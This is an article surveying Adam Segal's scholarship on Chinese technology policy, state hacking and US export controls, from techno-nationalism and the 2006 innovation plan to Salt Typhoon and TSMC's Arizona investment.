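# Adam Segal on China, technology and great-power competition

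## Early work on China and techno-nationalism, 2003–2011

Adam Segal is an American scholar of Chinese technology policy and its implications for the United States. He holds a chair in emerging technologies and national security at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), where he also directs the Digital and Cyberspace Policy Program. CFR, a New York think tank and membership organization that publishes *Foreign Affairs*, takes no institutional positions on policy, so its fellows speak for themselves. Before joining CFR, Segal was an arms control analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, where he wrote about missile defense, nuclear weapons and Asian security. He was also a State Department adviser in 2023–24. His CFR biography, *Adam Segal*, lists three books, *Digital Dragon* (2003), *Advantage* (2011) and *The Hacked World Order* (2016), and four CFR task force reports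 for which he was project director. Two of the reports are on cyberspace, one is on Chinese military power and one is on innovation and national security. Task force reports present a panel's agreed conclusions, so they are weaker evidence of Segal's own opinions than his books and his testimony to Congress's advisers.

Much of Segal's early work concerns techno-nationalism, the view that a state's security and standing depend on its own command of key technologies, and the policies that follow from that view. He developed a definition with the economist Barry Naughton in *Technology Development in the New Millenium* (2001), which took Japan and South Korea up to the 1980s as the model cases. Their governments accepted economic costs for the sake of independence, built up domestic capability in critical technologies and helped it spread across industries. By 2001, China had given up many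 of these tools and let in far more foreign investment than either country had. Naughton and Segal still called it strongly techno-nationalist, because they defined the term by the aim of autonomy from other states and not by the means used to pursue it. Private Chinese firms could now be national champions too.

### The 2006 plan

In early 2006 the Chinese government issued a science and technology plan running to 2020. The plan made *zizhu chuangxin*, or indigenous innovation, central to policy. The phrase meant developing technology at home to depend less on foreign suppliers. *China's Innovation Wall* (Segal 2010), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, explained the motive using the example of a DVD player. A Chinese factory had probably built the player, but the manufacturer owed a large royalty on each one sold to the European or Japanese companies that held the patents on its parts. Rising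 energy and labor costs were further reducing the manufacturer's profit.

The planners wanted China to stop buying "core technologies" abroad altogether in fields vital to the economy and national security. For technology in general they set a number. Dependence on other countries should fall from about 50 percent to 30 percent or less by 2020, with dependence measured as

technology imports ÷ (domestic R&D spending + technology imports).

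At 50 percent, the country spends as much on imported technology as on its own research and development. The plan would also raise R&D from 1.5 to 2.5 percent of GDP. If technology imports stayed constant as a share of GDP, that increase alone would lower the ratio to 37.5 percent (1.5 ÷ 4.0) and achieve well over half of the intended fall, even if the extra spending produced nothing new.

The plan listed state-directed "megaprojects" in fields such as nanotechnology, new drugs, aircraft and high-end microchips. Segal counted twenty in 2010 and eighteen in 2011. He noted in a blog post, *Won't be an Apple or Google in China*, that much of the rest of the plan reads like a blueprint for a Chinese Silicon Valley, with venture capital, small start-ups and ties between universities and industry. *China Drive for Indigenous Innovation* (2011) attributes the top-down design to a bureaucratic fight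 in which officials wary of ceding control beat scientists who wanted peer review.

Foreign companies objected mostly to how Beijing carried out the plan. In 2009 the government announced that products in its procurement catalog would have to contain indigenous innovation and be free of foreign intellectual property. Segal thought no high-tech product could meet these requirements, since research crosses borders. The following April the government told companies that wanted their products in the catalog to hand over the encryption codes for their smart cards and internet routers.

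Chips were the hardest item on the list. Advanced chips do the computing in phones, data centers and modern weapons, and only a handful of factories can make them, using machines that very few companies know how to build. A country that buys them from abroad is exposed to export controls, which are government rules that forbid or license the sale of listed goods, software or know-how to foreign buyers. Many of the listed items are "dual-use", meaning they have both civilian and military uses. Under American rules, an engineer in California may need a license even to show controlled technology to a foreign colleague. Naughton and Segal had reported in 2001 that China's costly projects to import chipmaking technology kept running late, and that the gap with the world's best had probably widened. They also wrote that Chinese policymakers feared the United States would exploit any real dependency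 once a backlash against China's rise set in.

### What held Chinese firms back

Segal's first book, *Digital Dragon: High-Technology Enterprises in China* (2002; CFR's biography gives 2003), compared "nongovernmental" enterprises (*minying qiye*) in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Xi'an. The government had created this hybrid category because ideology kept it from promoting private ownership. Segal found neither clear success nor abject failure, though firms in Beijing did best. Van Ryssen, reviewing the book in *Leonardo*, saw local variation in investment, property-rights rules and government supervision as the key factor. The *China Quarterly* review (2003) pointed out that the book is more about policies toward high-tech firms than about the firms.

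Segal's paper with Naughton explains part of the mechanism. Under the 863 program, a state research plan begun in 1986, officials spread limited funds over an average of 1,044 projects a year, which left about $5,000 per researcher between 1988 and 1994. Chinese organizations spent about half the purchase price of a foreign technology on learning to use it, while Korean and Japanese organizations spent two to three times the price. Trade rules made things worse. Foreign-owned plants making hard disk drives could import parts duty-free only if they exported everything they made, so drives meant for computers in China left the country and came back, and local suppliers learned almost nothing from the nearby plants. Legend, the computer maker that later became Lenovo, prospered under looser arrangements. Scientists from the Chinese Academy of Sciences founded it in 1984 with a loan from the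 academy, and by late 1996 its PC was the best-selling in China.

If firms like Legend did well with the state at some distance, heavier state support might do harm. The title of *The Siren Song of Technonationalism* (Kang and Segal 2006), an essay Segal wrote with the political scientist David Kang for the *Far Eastern Economic Review*, presents techno-nationalism as a lure. In *The Civilian High-technology Economy* (2006), his March testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, Segal explained how techno-nationalism could defeat its own purpose, using the telecommunications equipment maker Huawei as his example. Government backing had helped Huawei, but such backing also reduces market pressure, encourages firms to compete for favors, and makes officials who have sunk money and political credit into a company reluctant to let it fail. The state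 may gain in one firm but lose across the system, and Segal saw "pockets of excellence" in China without a widespread process of innovation around them. He acknowledged that this might not matter in a war over Taiwan, where a few good technologies and Russian weapons already made a big difference.

Credit was part of the trouble because banks lent according to political need, propping up failing state companies to avoid unemployment. In one Chinese government survey, two-thirds of enterprises named lack of funding as their biggest problem. Five years later, again before the commission, Segal (2011) described in *Chinese Technology Policy and American Innovation* how this shortage affected what firms invented. Start-ups that could not raise private capital turned to local governments and state technology plans. Officials tended to equate the cutting edge with existing products, such as the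 latest Intel processor, so the funding rewarded copying and reverse engineering.

Segal argued that China lacked the "software of innovation", the social, political and cultural institutions that move ideas from the laboratory to the market. It was quickly building the hardware, which consists of labs, budgets and patents. But the patent figures overstated its progress. The government subsidized filing fees, gave tax breaks to companies that filed and even changed inventors' residence permits, and many of the filings covered designs or minor "utility" patents that receive no substantial review. Political control also hurt research. When Google pulled back from China in 2010 after hackers stole its intellectual property, 84 percent of the 784 scientists who answered a *Nature* survey said that losing Google would hamper their work.

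The best evidence is TD-SCDMA, a Chinese standard for third-generation mobile networks, because Segal wrote about it at both ends of the decade. In 2001 he and Naughton described it as an attempt to use the size of China's home market to gain influence over global standards. Industry experts already thought it offered too little and came too late. In 2011 Segal reported that it was slower and less stable than its international rival, that the government had let two of the three Chinese operators use foreign technology, and that the third, China Mobile, was trying to move on from it as quickly as possible.

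### What the United States should do

Segal thought Washington should push back against China's policy, even if the policy was likely to fail on its own terms, but should not expect much. China's leaders were committed to the goal, so defeating one policy would only lead to another, a pattern Segal compared to Whac-A-Mole. Pressure worked best when Japan, the European Union and business joined in. Strong American expressions of concern in January 2011 had helped get China to promise to separate procurement from innovation policy. Segal also saw possible allies inside China, among officials who remembered the benefits of openness and companies that wanted to sell abroad.

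The damage to American companies from China's indigenous innovation policies looked bearable so far. In a 2011 survey by the American Chamber of Commerce in China, 26 percent of members said they had already lost business because of the policies and 40 percent expected harm in the future, yet American companies were also reporting higher revenues and profits. Segal worried more about a slower effect in the United States. Research depends on networks of firms, investors and universities, which could break up if companies moved their laboratories to China, whether under pressure or to be near customers. The policies might then weaken American innovation without helping China's much.

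Segal developed his answer at book length in *Advantage*. In *Reviving American Innovation*, a CFR blog post, he called the book "cautiously optimistic" at a time when much of the debate was about American decline. His optimism rested on a forecast that Asia would probably take several decades to close the gap appreciably, according to *The Innovation Challenge*, Hemphill's (2012) chapter-by-chapter review. Segal advises the United States to build on its "software". In his 2011 testimony, he recommended doing so through more money for early-stage companies and risky research, a 20 percent tax break on R&D spending for collaborative projects, and an easier path to citizenship for skilled immigrants.

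Segal also discussed export controls in the book. He accepted that the government must protect sensitive technologies, but noted that defense planners worried less about chips than about knowledge of how to make them. Controls on knowledge restrict people, and he thought that restricting access to foreign scientists and engineers would harm the country more than a leak of technology secrets.

Hemphill was only partly persuaded. He replied that openness must stop firmly at technologies related to national security, and he expected little from Segal's proposals for worker retraining and trade adjustment assistance. Publishers Weekly, reviewing *Advantage*, found some of the prescriptions vague, and the complaint has some force on export controls. Segal and Hemphill both wanted to protect the most sensitive technologies, but they disagreed about how many to include. According to Hemphill, Segal's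 principle is to weigh how each restriction would help and harm American innovation, which gives officials no threshold for deciding on a license application.

### Two other accounts of techno-nationalism

Evan Feigenbaum, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former State Department official, traces Chinese techno-nationalism back to the Korean War in *The Deep Roots and Long Branches of Chinese Technonationalism* (2017). American threats, and later the Soviet Union's decision to cut off weapons supplies, convinced Mao Zedong and his colleagues that they had to end their dependence on foreigners. In 1961, in the middle of a famine, a secret report on Japan's technical progress tipped an internal debate toward investing in cutting-edge technology. The 863 program later brought the same thinking into the civilian economy. In his account, the 2006 plan is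 one more expression of beliefs that have lasted through five leaders, while Segal's essay treats it as the source of the current dispute. Feigenbaum's practical advice is much the same as Segal's, since he too expected foreign pressure to change little and thought top-down innovation prone to bad incentives.

Feigenbaum (2019), in *In Asia, Disruptive Technonationalism Returns*, applies the term "techno-nationalist" to people of any nationality who regard technology as fundamental to security and competitiveness. Segal comes close to fitting that description. In *Is America Losing Its Edge?* (Segal, 2004), he argued that American primacy rests largely on developing new technologies faster than anyone else. He shares the techno-nationalists' premise about power but favors the opposite policy, because he thinks a country stays ahead by letting people and ideas in.

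*The Rise of Techno-Nationalism*, a 2023 report by Tianyu Fang and Tim Hwang for the Washington think tank New America, applies the term to American policy. Fang and Hwang use it to mean a belief that rivalry with China is zero-sum and depends on technological superiority, combined with a willingness to let national security override civil rights, competition and free expression. One of their two case studies is China's social credit system, which some Western media described as a scorecard for every citizen, though it mainly targets businesses and took early inspiration from American credit-reporting firms. The other is the Chinese-owned video app TikTok. Members of Congress attacked it over addiction, privacy and misinformation, problems that American platforms share, and then proposed restrictions aimed at foreign firms. Fang and Hwang describe a leading power that fears losing its place,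 whereas Naughton and Segal described a latecomer seeking autonomy. Yet Fang and Hwang also argue, in an objection that would fit in *Advantage*, that a narrow contest over technology distracts Washington from the talent and economic openness that produce technology.

### The early doubts in 2026

Segal's timetable was too slow. In *Advantage* (2011), he wrote that China would need decades to catch up appreciably. Thirteen years later, Atkinson (2024), in *The World's Innovation Fire-Breathing Dragon*, judged China on course to produce new-to-the-world innovations at nearly the pace of the United States and its allies, or faster. Chinese firms now also make the best open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. This is hard to reconcile with the 2011 claim that money and laboratories would not be enough without the rule of law and a culture of openness, because Chinese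 politics has become more closed since then.

The case against state direction has held up better. DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese developers, grew out of a hedge fund and was not on any planner's list of megaprojects. This fits the pattern in *Digital Dragon*, where entrepreneurs did well when the state kept some distance. The state still deserves part of the credit because it paid for the universities that trained the engineers. Strength in one field could also be just a pocket of excellence. Segal raised this difficulty in 2006, when he asked the commission how anyone would know that the pockets had grown into something systemic. He answered that no set of metrics could settle it, and that analysts would have to look at how well universities, companies and the military worked together.

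## The Hacked World Order and the contest over the internet, from 2012

Chinese hackers were stealing core technologies from foreign companies while planners in Beijing tried to develop them at home. Segal's work on this theft led him to the broader subject of how governments use computer networks against one another. In *The Hacked World Order* (2016), he argued that states had reasserted control over the internet, which many engineers and activists had expected states to be unable to govern.

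### Year Zero

Segal dates the change to the twelve months from June 2012 to June 2013, when governments began to attack and spy online in full public view. He calls this period Year Zero and compares it to 1947, when the two sides of the Cold War became clear. Hacking was older, as he concedes, and the United States had used cyber weapons against Serbia in the 1990s.

The first event was a leak in June 2012, when American officials disclosed details of Olympic Games, an operation against Iran's nuclear program. Its best-known tool was Stuxnet, malicious software that the United States allegedly developed with Israel. The computers controlling the uranium centrifuges at Natanz had no internet connection, so someone may have carried Stuxnet in on a thumb drive. It sped the motors up and slowed them down until they tore themselves apart, while sending the operators false readings. Iran had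 to replace 1,000 machines. Earlier malware had mostly stolen or erased data rather than damaging equipment. Stuxnet's strategic effect is unclear. Some American officials estimated that it delayed Iran's program by eighteen months to two years, while other experts thought the repairs had taught Iranian scientists to build better centrifuges.

In retaliation, a group that American officials linked to Iran flooded almost fifty financial institutions with junk traffic, and the Shamoon malware forced Saudi Arabia's state oil company to replace 30,000 computers. Chinese hackers kept stealing from technology companies, law firms and newspapers. About twice a month, Segal himself received an e-mail that appeared to come from CFR's president, with an attachment he attributed to hackers in China.

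The year ended in June 2013, when the *Guardian* began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), which does America's electronic spying. The documents showed that the NSA collected records of Americans' phone calls, obtained foreigners' data from companies such as Google and Apple, and listened to the calls of allied leaders. The *Guardian* published the first of them two days before President Obama met President Xi Jinping in California and warned him about Chinese hacking.

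The leaks also undercut a report on keeping the internet open, which a CFR task force directed by Segal had just published. At the book's launch event, *How States Maneuver in Cyberspace*, Segal said Snowden had blown up the report's three assumptions: that other countries saw the United States as a positive force online, that American technology companies were pushing in the same direction as Washington, and that Germany and Brazil would make useful partners.

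Year Zero marks a change in public knowledge more than in government conduct. Jeffrey I., reviewing *The Hacked World Order* for the CIA journal *Studies in Intelligence* in 2018, thought that many foreign governments had undoubtedly known the outlines of American operations before 2012. He thought disclosure mattered because it put domestic pressure on leaders, which turned a specialist worry into a foreign policy issue.

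### Weapons, rumors and private companies

In comparing cyber conflict with the Cold War, Segal mostly lists differences. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, their rivals know roughly what each arsenal contains, and a target would identify the attacker before the missiles landed. By Segal's count, about twenty-nine countries had units for offensive hacking, and nobody could count their weapons. A cyber weapon usually depends on a software flaw that the target will repair after seeing the weapon used, so countries have a strong incentive to strike first in a crisis.

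Identifying attackers is also slow. In 2014, soon after Washington tightened sanctions on Russia, hackers took contact details for about 83 million households and small businesses from JPMorgan Chase. Officials reportedly could not tell Obama whether the hack was ordinary theft or retaliation for the sanctions, and a former head of the NSA publicly speculated that the Kremlin had ordered it. The investigation ended in a securities-fraud case, with four arrests in Israel and Florida.

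Segal expected a steady run of espionage and disruption rather than a "digital Pearl Harbor". At the book's launch he estimated that five to seven states could do physical damage through a network, but he thought a surprise strike very unlikely. Some disruption works by deceiving people. In April 2013 the Syrian Electronic Army, a group of hackers who supported the Assad government, took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of a bomb attack on Obama. Trading programs reacted to the keywords, and the stock market lost $136 billion in value within seconds before it recovered.

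Governments cannot manage any of this alone, because companies own most of the equipment. More than 90 percent of American military and intelligence communications travel over private networks. The security firm Mandiant did the work of an intelligence agency in 2013 when it traced the hacking of the *New York Times* to a unit of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Companies also have their own interests. Google earned 58 percent of its 2014 revenue outside the United States and Facebook 55 percent, and after the Snowden leaks they needed to show foreign customers that they were not working for the NSA. Segal predicted that Washington and Silicon Valley would never fully repair their relationship. The book came out as Apple was refusing to help the government unlock an iPhone.

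His main forecast, "a highly contested, nationally divided cyberspace", follows from geography and distrust. Nearly every part of the internet sits on some country's territory, so governments can order companies to store data locally, demand to inspect their source code or arrest their staff. Snowden's disclosures gave even friendly governments a reason to do so. Brazil planned new cables so that its traffic would no longer pass through Miami. Segal advised keeping the open internet as a distant goal, much as presidents speak of a world without nuclear weapons, and in the meantime improving defenses at home, reaching a truce with the technology companies and building a coalition of like-minded countries.

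Reviewers preferred the book's diagnosis to its advice. The political scientist Henry Farrell, in Lawfare, called it by far the best recent book on cybersecurity, but doubted that Washington could reassure other democracies without rethinking civil liberties, since legal protections mostly don't extend to surveillance across borders. Gary Schmitt (2016), of the American Enterprise Institute, objected in *Waging War in Zeros and Ones*, a *Wall Street Journal* review, that rules agreed among allies would not restrain Russia, China or Iran. To deter those countries, the United States would have to show what it can do, but a cyber weapon loses much of its value once an enemy has seen it. Schmitt added that Segal recommends cooperation with companies and then lists all the reasons it has failed. Jeffrey I., a consultant to the NSA, complained of uneven editing and noted that the book's account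 of American capabilities seemed to rest largely on press reports about the leaks.

Farrell's objection is more damaging, because the coalition was supposed to make up for America's declining influence. Schmitt's objection was partly out of date when he made it. He wrote that naming, shaming and a few sanctions had barely slowed the autocracies, but Chinese hacking of American companies was already falling.

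### The line between spying and stealing

American officials hold that states may steal secrets for their national security but should not steal them to help their companies. By this standard, Chinese hackers who copy the plans of a jet engine commit ordinary espionage if they give them to China's air force, but break the rule if they pass them to an aircraft manufacturer.

Other governments had reasons to reject this rule. A techno-nationalist government sees the engine plans as serving national security wherever they end up. A country whose companies already lead also gives up little by following the rule. After Snowden, Beijing called American complaints hypocritical. Washington did not propose the rule to the United Nations expert group on cyberspace for its 2015 report. The Diplomat's *Evaluating the US-China Cybersecurity Agreement, Part 1* (2017) says a likely reason is that China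 and Russia would have blocked it.

In early 2013, Segal said of publicly blaming China that "the time for naming and shaming has passed" (ChinaFile's *Cyber Attacks*, 2013). The Obama administration then went beyond blame and indicted five PLA officers in 2014. In the summer of 2015, press reports suggested that it was about to sanction senior Chinese officials and state companies. Beijing sent a high-ranking party official to negotiate before Xi's visit to Washington that September. The two presidents then announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets to give companies an advantage. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2021), no Chinese leader had previously accepted the American distinction between this kind of theft and other espionage.

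The security company FireEye found that network break-ins by the China-based groups it tracked fell from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016. Segal reported these figures with some caution in *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*, since better hackers are harder to detect and some had found other targets. The Russian firm Kaspersky found that Chinese attacks on Russia's defense, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016. The decline had also begun before the agreement. In his chapter on the United States for an Australian Strategic Policy Institute report, summarized in ASPI's *Hacking for ca$h* (2018), Segal stressed two causes inside China. Xi's anticorruption campaign caught army hackers who were using the state's equipment after hours for private profit, and a reorganization focused the PLA's cyber forces on military goals.

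By late 2018 American officials were saying that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. Segal and Laskai offered two possible explanations in *A New Old Threat*. Beijing may never have meant to stop. It was already moving commercial espionage from the army to the more skilled Ministry of State Security, and it won diplomatic credit for a lull it had planned anyway. Or Beijing may have held back for as long as restraint brought better relations, and lost its reason to do so when the Trump administration imposed tariffs and restricted Chinese investment. Segal had anticipated this second possibility in April 2017, when he told the Los Angeles Times that if relations soured, hacking would be an easy way for China to show displeasure.

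The first explanation for the change of agency fits the dates better, because Segal mentioned reports of a shift to the ministry at his book launch, before Donald Trump took office. The trade war may still explain why the hacking picked up again. Ross Rustici of the security firm Cybereason made that argument in C4ISRNET's *What happens when the US-China cyber agreement isn't working* (2018), saying that China had signed the cyber agreement for fear of tariffs and then got the tariffs anyway.

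It is also possible that China mostly kept to the letter of the deal. A 2018 analysis from CNAS, a Washington think tank, found fairly limited evidence of intrusions that plainly broke its terms, since a government that promises not to "knowingly" support theft can avoid learning about it. Segal and Laskai saw a similar loophole in that a hacker who breaks into a company making goods with both civilian and military uses can always claim a security motive. In *Is China Still Stealing Western Intellectual Property?*, Segal argued that the proper measure was the harm to American economic interests rather than the number of intrusions.

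### China's alternative

In *When China Rules the Web*, a 2018 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Segal shifted his focus from what China took through the internet to its goals for the internet itself. He identified four: a controlled domestic internet, less dependence on foreign equipment, better defense against attack, and "cyber sovereignty", the principle that each state governs the internet within its borders. The United States preferred a looser arrangement in which engineers, companies and civic groups set the rules along with governments.

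China pursued its principle at home by fining the largest platforms for carrying banned content and making companies store data inside the country. At the United Nations, it could count on support from developing countries that also wanted more control. Chinese diplomats had accepted in 2013 that international law applies to cyberspace, but they resisted working out how. In 2017 a UN expert group failed to produce a report, partly because China and Russia opposed language endorsing a right of self-defense. Segal expected trade to matter more than diplomacy. The equipment maker ZTE was working in over 50 of the 64 countries along the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure program, and was selling surveillance and data services to cities from Ethiopia to Laos.

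Segal concluded that, whatever Washington did, the future of cyberspace would be "much less American and much more Chinese." This claim is bolder than the book's, since an internet divided among sovereign states need not be Chinese. Segal's evidence for it is also mixed. He noted that governments had their own reasons for adopting local-storage rules, and that Beijing often failed to turn its companies' contracts into political influence. His recommendations were modest by comparison. He wanted Washington to offer developing countries a practical alternative to the United Nations and to talk to Beijing directly about acceptable behavior.

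### Digital solidarity

Segal got a chance to write that alternative as a senior adviser in the State Department's cyberspace bureau from April 2023 to June 2024, where he led work on the department's *International Cyberspace and Digital Policy Strategy* (2024). Its central idea was "digital solidarity", under which countries help one another after cyberattacks and richer ones help partners build secure networks and the skills to run them. Segal described this idea to GovCIO Media & Research as a counter to the digital sovereignty that many authoritarian states promote. The strategy covered everything from undersea cables to satellites, he told Federal News Network, whereas the last public one, about ten years earlier, had dealt mainly with the internet.

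The strategy turned the coalition described in the book into policy. Segal tested drafts on partners in Singapore and Europe and negotiated the wording with eighteen other agencies. In *Cyber Wars*, a Hoover Institution interview from January 2025, he said that the United States gains when its partners' economies are innovative too, and that it would be a poor outcome if all of the top ten AI companies were American.

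But some people in democracies also support digital sovereignty. While Segal was writing the book, a French official complained to him that American platforms treated European companies as subcontractors. *A New Future for Digital Solidarity?*, a CSIS analysis of the strategy, gives China's 2021 data protection law as an example of digital sovereignty and adds that China modeled it on the European Union's law. Farrell's doubt about reassuring other democracies therefore applies to the strategy too, since promises of mutual aid do not settle what American agencies may collect on Europeans.

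Segal told the Hoover Institution that the Biden administration should have started talking to China about cyberspace much earlier. He expected the new Trump administration to drop digital solidarity, but thought it should keep the work against ransomware. He was more hopeful about the effort to steer other countries away from Chinese network equipment, which Congress helped support with a $50 million fund. The new secretary of state, Marco Rubio, seemed to him to fully back the effort.

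### Salt Typhoon and after

In a campaign known as Salt Typhoon, Chinese hackers spent years inside American telephone companies, including Verizon, AT&T and T-Mobile. Segal published an essay about it, "China Has Raised the Cyber Stakes", in *Foreign Affairs* on January 21, 2025. According to its subtitle, the hack had revealed "America's profound vulnerability". Eight days later, in the Hoover interview, he distinguished Salt Typhoon from Volt Typhoon, in which hackers left malware in critical infrastructure, such as ports, for possible use in a war over Taiwan. Lonergan and Poznansky (2025) make the same distinction between spying and preparing for conflict in *A Tale of Two Typhoons*.

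Salt Typhoon was permissible under the American rule of 2015. Segal said that Washington could hardly condemn political spying that it does itself, and that the remedy was better defense. Even Volt Typhoon was hard to call a violation, because the United Nations norm forbids interfering with critical infrastructure in peacetime, and Beijing could reply that its hackers had entered the systems without interfering. Segal observed that American officials called the operation dangerous and escalatory but did not say it broke a norm.

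The case for defense is strong because the intruders did not need to be especially clever. War on the Rocks' *The Myth of Sophistication* recounts a December 2025 Senate hearing where the intrusions were blamed on old equipment, weak passwords and patches left uninstalled for years. The carriers had still not convincingly shown that the hackers were gone.

Segal now wants more than defense. In *The Cyber Gap*, a CFR report from September 2026, Ferren, Segal and Doshi recommend offensive operations against Chinese hacking campaigns, sanctions, and liability for companies that sell insecure products. They acknowledge that past American operations disrupted individual campaigns without seriously reducing China's capacity, so the main argument for more of them is that they would allow time for repairs. ASPI's *Defence, not more assertive cyber activity, is the right response*, published in 2025,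 warns that China could cite such operations to justify its own.

Much of what Segal predicted in the book has happened. He wrote that the United States might never again be as strong in cyberspace as it was then, and *Not Out of Control* (Herpig 2026) cites a Dutch military intelligence assessment that China's offensive capabilities are now probably on par with America's. The internet has become more divided, and Russia's 2019 "sovereign internet" law is among the clearest cases. There has been no digital Pearl Harbor, though Volt Typhoon shows that China has prepared for attacks on civilian systems. The truce with industry has fared worst. Companies still see more of China's hacking than the government does. Segal hoped in the book for agreements on sharing data, but he and his colleagues now want Washington to make large technology providers share what they know.

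Schmitt's point about adversaries also looks stronger than it did in 2016, because the CFR report finds that American efforts to deter China have not changed its behavior. Segal partly blames the president. After meeting Xi in Beijing in May 2026, Trump told reporters he had told Xi, "We do a lot of stuff to you that you don't know about." Segal objected in *The U.S. Is Highly Vulnerable to Cyber Threats From China* that treating the two countries' hacking as equivalent undermines any warning to Beijing. But he had said in the Hoover interview, while discussing attacks on critical infrastructure, that there was "no doubt that the US does the same thing".

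## The tech cold war, export controls and Chinese self-reliance, from 2018

The 2015 cyber agreement dealt with technology that China stole. From 2018 Washington also restricted what Chinese companies could buy openly, and Segal spent much of the next three years studying how China would respond. He concluded that the restrictions would first hurt Chinese technology companies and then commit them to a self-reliance program that many had resisted.

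### The ZTE ban

In April 2018 the Commerce Department banned American firms from selling parts and software to ZTE for seven years. ZTE had illegally shipped American goods to Iran and then violated its settlement with the government. The company depended on American chips, so the ban threatened its survival. Washington later lifted the ban in return for a $1 billion fine.

In *Seizing Core Technologies* (2019), Segal treats the ban as the event that made China's dependence plain to its leaders. Days later, Xi Jinping called core technologies "important instruments of the state" for the first time. Xi had already demanded breakthroughs in core technologies in 2016, and the Made in China 2025 plan to upgrade manufacturing was under way, but the ban gave the policy urgency in a year when China imported more than $300 billion worth of chips.

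Segal found wide agreement among Chinese officials and academics that Washington wanted to contain China. Most of the analysts he read attributed American policy to panic about China's rise and dismissed the stated complaints about subsidies and theft. People who hold this view have little reason to make concessions, because they would expect the pressure to continue even if the subsidies or the theft stopped.

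Segal described a five-part Chinese response. The first part was to spend more on core technologies at home. Premier Li Keqiang left the name "Made in China 2025" out of his March 2019 speech to the legislature, but promised support for the same industries. Second, companies protected their supply chains. Huawei stockpiled Japanese components and talked to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes most of the world's advanced chips, about moving some production to Nanjing. Third, investors looked for technology outside the United States. Chinese investment in American technology firms had fallen from $18.7 billion in 2016 to $2.2 billion in 2018. Fourth, diplomats presented Chinese technology as a benefit to the world, while Huawei's chairman argued that its equipment hindered American spying. Fifth, hackers would keep stealing intellectual property.

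Some Chinese analysts wanted education reform, less politics in research funding and more foreign talent, but Segal thought Beijing would not take this path. He had earlier hoped these analysts might be allies of the United States inside China. They had been a minority before 2018, and he expected the technology war to weaken them further. He advised the United States to work with Europe and Asia, so that the dispute would look less like American containment and more like a conflict between China's development model and open economies generally.

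### The forecast of a tech cold war

In "The Coming Tech Cold War With China", a 2020 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Segal described an American strategy of restricting the flow of technology to China, restructuring global supply chains, and investing in emerging technologies at home. He expected a new president only to fine-tune it. By "tech cold war" he meant a long contest in which each side restricts technology flows and builds up its own capacity. He cited an estimate that such a contest would cost $3.5 trillion over five years.

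Segal doubted the cold war comparison. He told a student journalist in *Adam Segal on the US-China Tech War* (Clarke, 2019) that the Soviet and American economies were barely connected, whereas China and the United States depend on each other. He still thought the term captured both sides' belief that a few technologies decide national security, and the growing likelihood that the world would split into technological spheres of influence. He warned that overly broad controls would be ineffective and hurt American industry. Earlier that year, in Carnegie Council's *A U.S.-China Tech Cold War?* (2019), he had praised the Trump administration for thinking about how to protect technology at home, but said "there's no way we're going to slow the Chinese down". He preferred that the United States "run faster", much as he had advised in *Advantage*.

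President Biden kept all three parts of the strategy, but he did more than "fine-tune" the first. On October 7, 2022, his administration stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China, a step that CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* called a landmark in relations between the two countries. The rules also covered software and the machines that make advanced chips. According to CSIS's *Assessing the New Semiconductor Export Controls*, the equipment rules were perhaps the most critical, because they limited what China could make as well as what it could buy. The new controls restricted a whole country's access to a class of technology, whereas the ZTE ban had punished one company for breaking the law.

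TSMC's expansion in Arizona combines the other two parts of the strategy. In March 2025 the company announced that it would invest another $100 billion there, for a total of $165 billion and six factories. Segal analyzed the decision in *Unpacking TSMC's $100 Billion Investment in the United States*, written with David Sacks, a CFR fellow (not the Trump administration's AI adviser of the same name). Biden had used subsidies to bring TSMC to Arizona, including $6.6 billion in grants. Trump called the subsidy program ridiculous and threatened tariffs of 25 to 100 percent on imported chips. Segal and Sacks thought TSMC probably wanted to avoid the tariffs, secure the grants it had already won, and show Trump that Taiwan was indispensable to AI.

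Some Taiwanese feared that the investment would weaken the "silicon shield", the theory that China will not attack Taiwan because Chinese factories need its chips, and that the United States will defend Taiwan because American factories need them too. If TSMC can make the same chips in Arizona, the United States has less reason to defend the island. Segal and Sacks answered that most of the most advanced chips would probably still come from Taiwan in the near term, and that American commitments to Taiwan are older than its chip industry. They expected the deal at least to stabilize relations. Tariff pressure continued to produce results, and in a trade agreement the following January, Taiwanese technology companies committed at least $250 billion to the United States, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Taiwan Strikes Deal to Restore Chip Manufacturing to Arizona*.

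### How controls bring companies into line with the state

Made in China 2025 set a target that 70 percent of the semiconductors used in China would be made there by 2025. In *China's Move to Greater Self Reliance* (2021), Segal cited an estimate of 16 percent for 2021. Some of the money invested in chipmaking had gone to fraudsters. A company called HSMC promised local officials in Wuhan that it would make 14-nanometer chips and soon compete with TSMC. The officials, jealous of a neighboring district with a memory-chip factory, put in 15.3 billion yuan before the scheme collapsed. Tsinghua Unigroup, a much larger and legitimate chip investor, was facing bankruptcy proceedings.

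Segal nevertheless thought China's longer-term prospects were better than these failures suggested. He wrote that Beijing was behaving like a venture capitalist and could tolerate waste if the general level of technology rose. This view departed from his 2006 warning that state backing weakens market discipline. He had come to think American pressure was supplying some of the discipline the state could not.

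The argument starts with the period before 2018, when a Chinese phone maker competing abroad needed the best parts, which were often American. It therefore ignored or resisted officials who wanted it to buy "secure and controllable" Chinese technology. Export controls made relying on American parts riskier, because a company might lose access to them. After seeing what happened to ZTE, even companies that Washington had not yet sanctioned had reason to buy inferior domestic parts as insurance and to help the makers improve them.

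Chinese suppliers then gained demanding customers, which subsidies had never bought them. In about eighteen months Huawei took stakes in more than twenty semiconductor companies. One of its advanced phones had roughly 60 percent Chinese components, more than double the share in its predecessor. The chipmakers SMIC and Yangtze Memory were testing production lines that used no American equipment. Segal quoted the analyst Dan Wang, who argued that Washington had "inadvertently done more than any party directive" to encourage private investment in Chinese technology.

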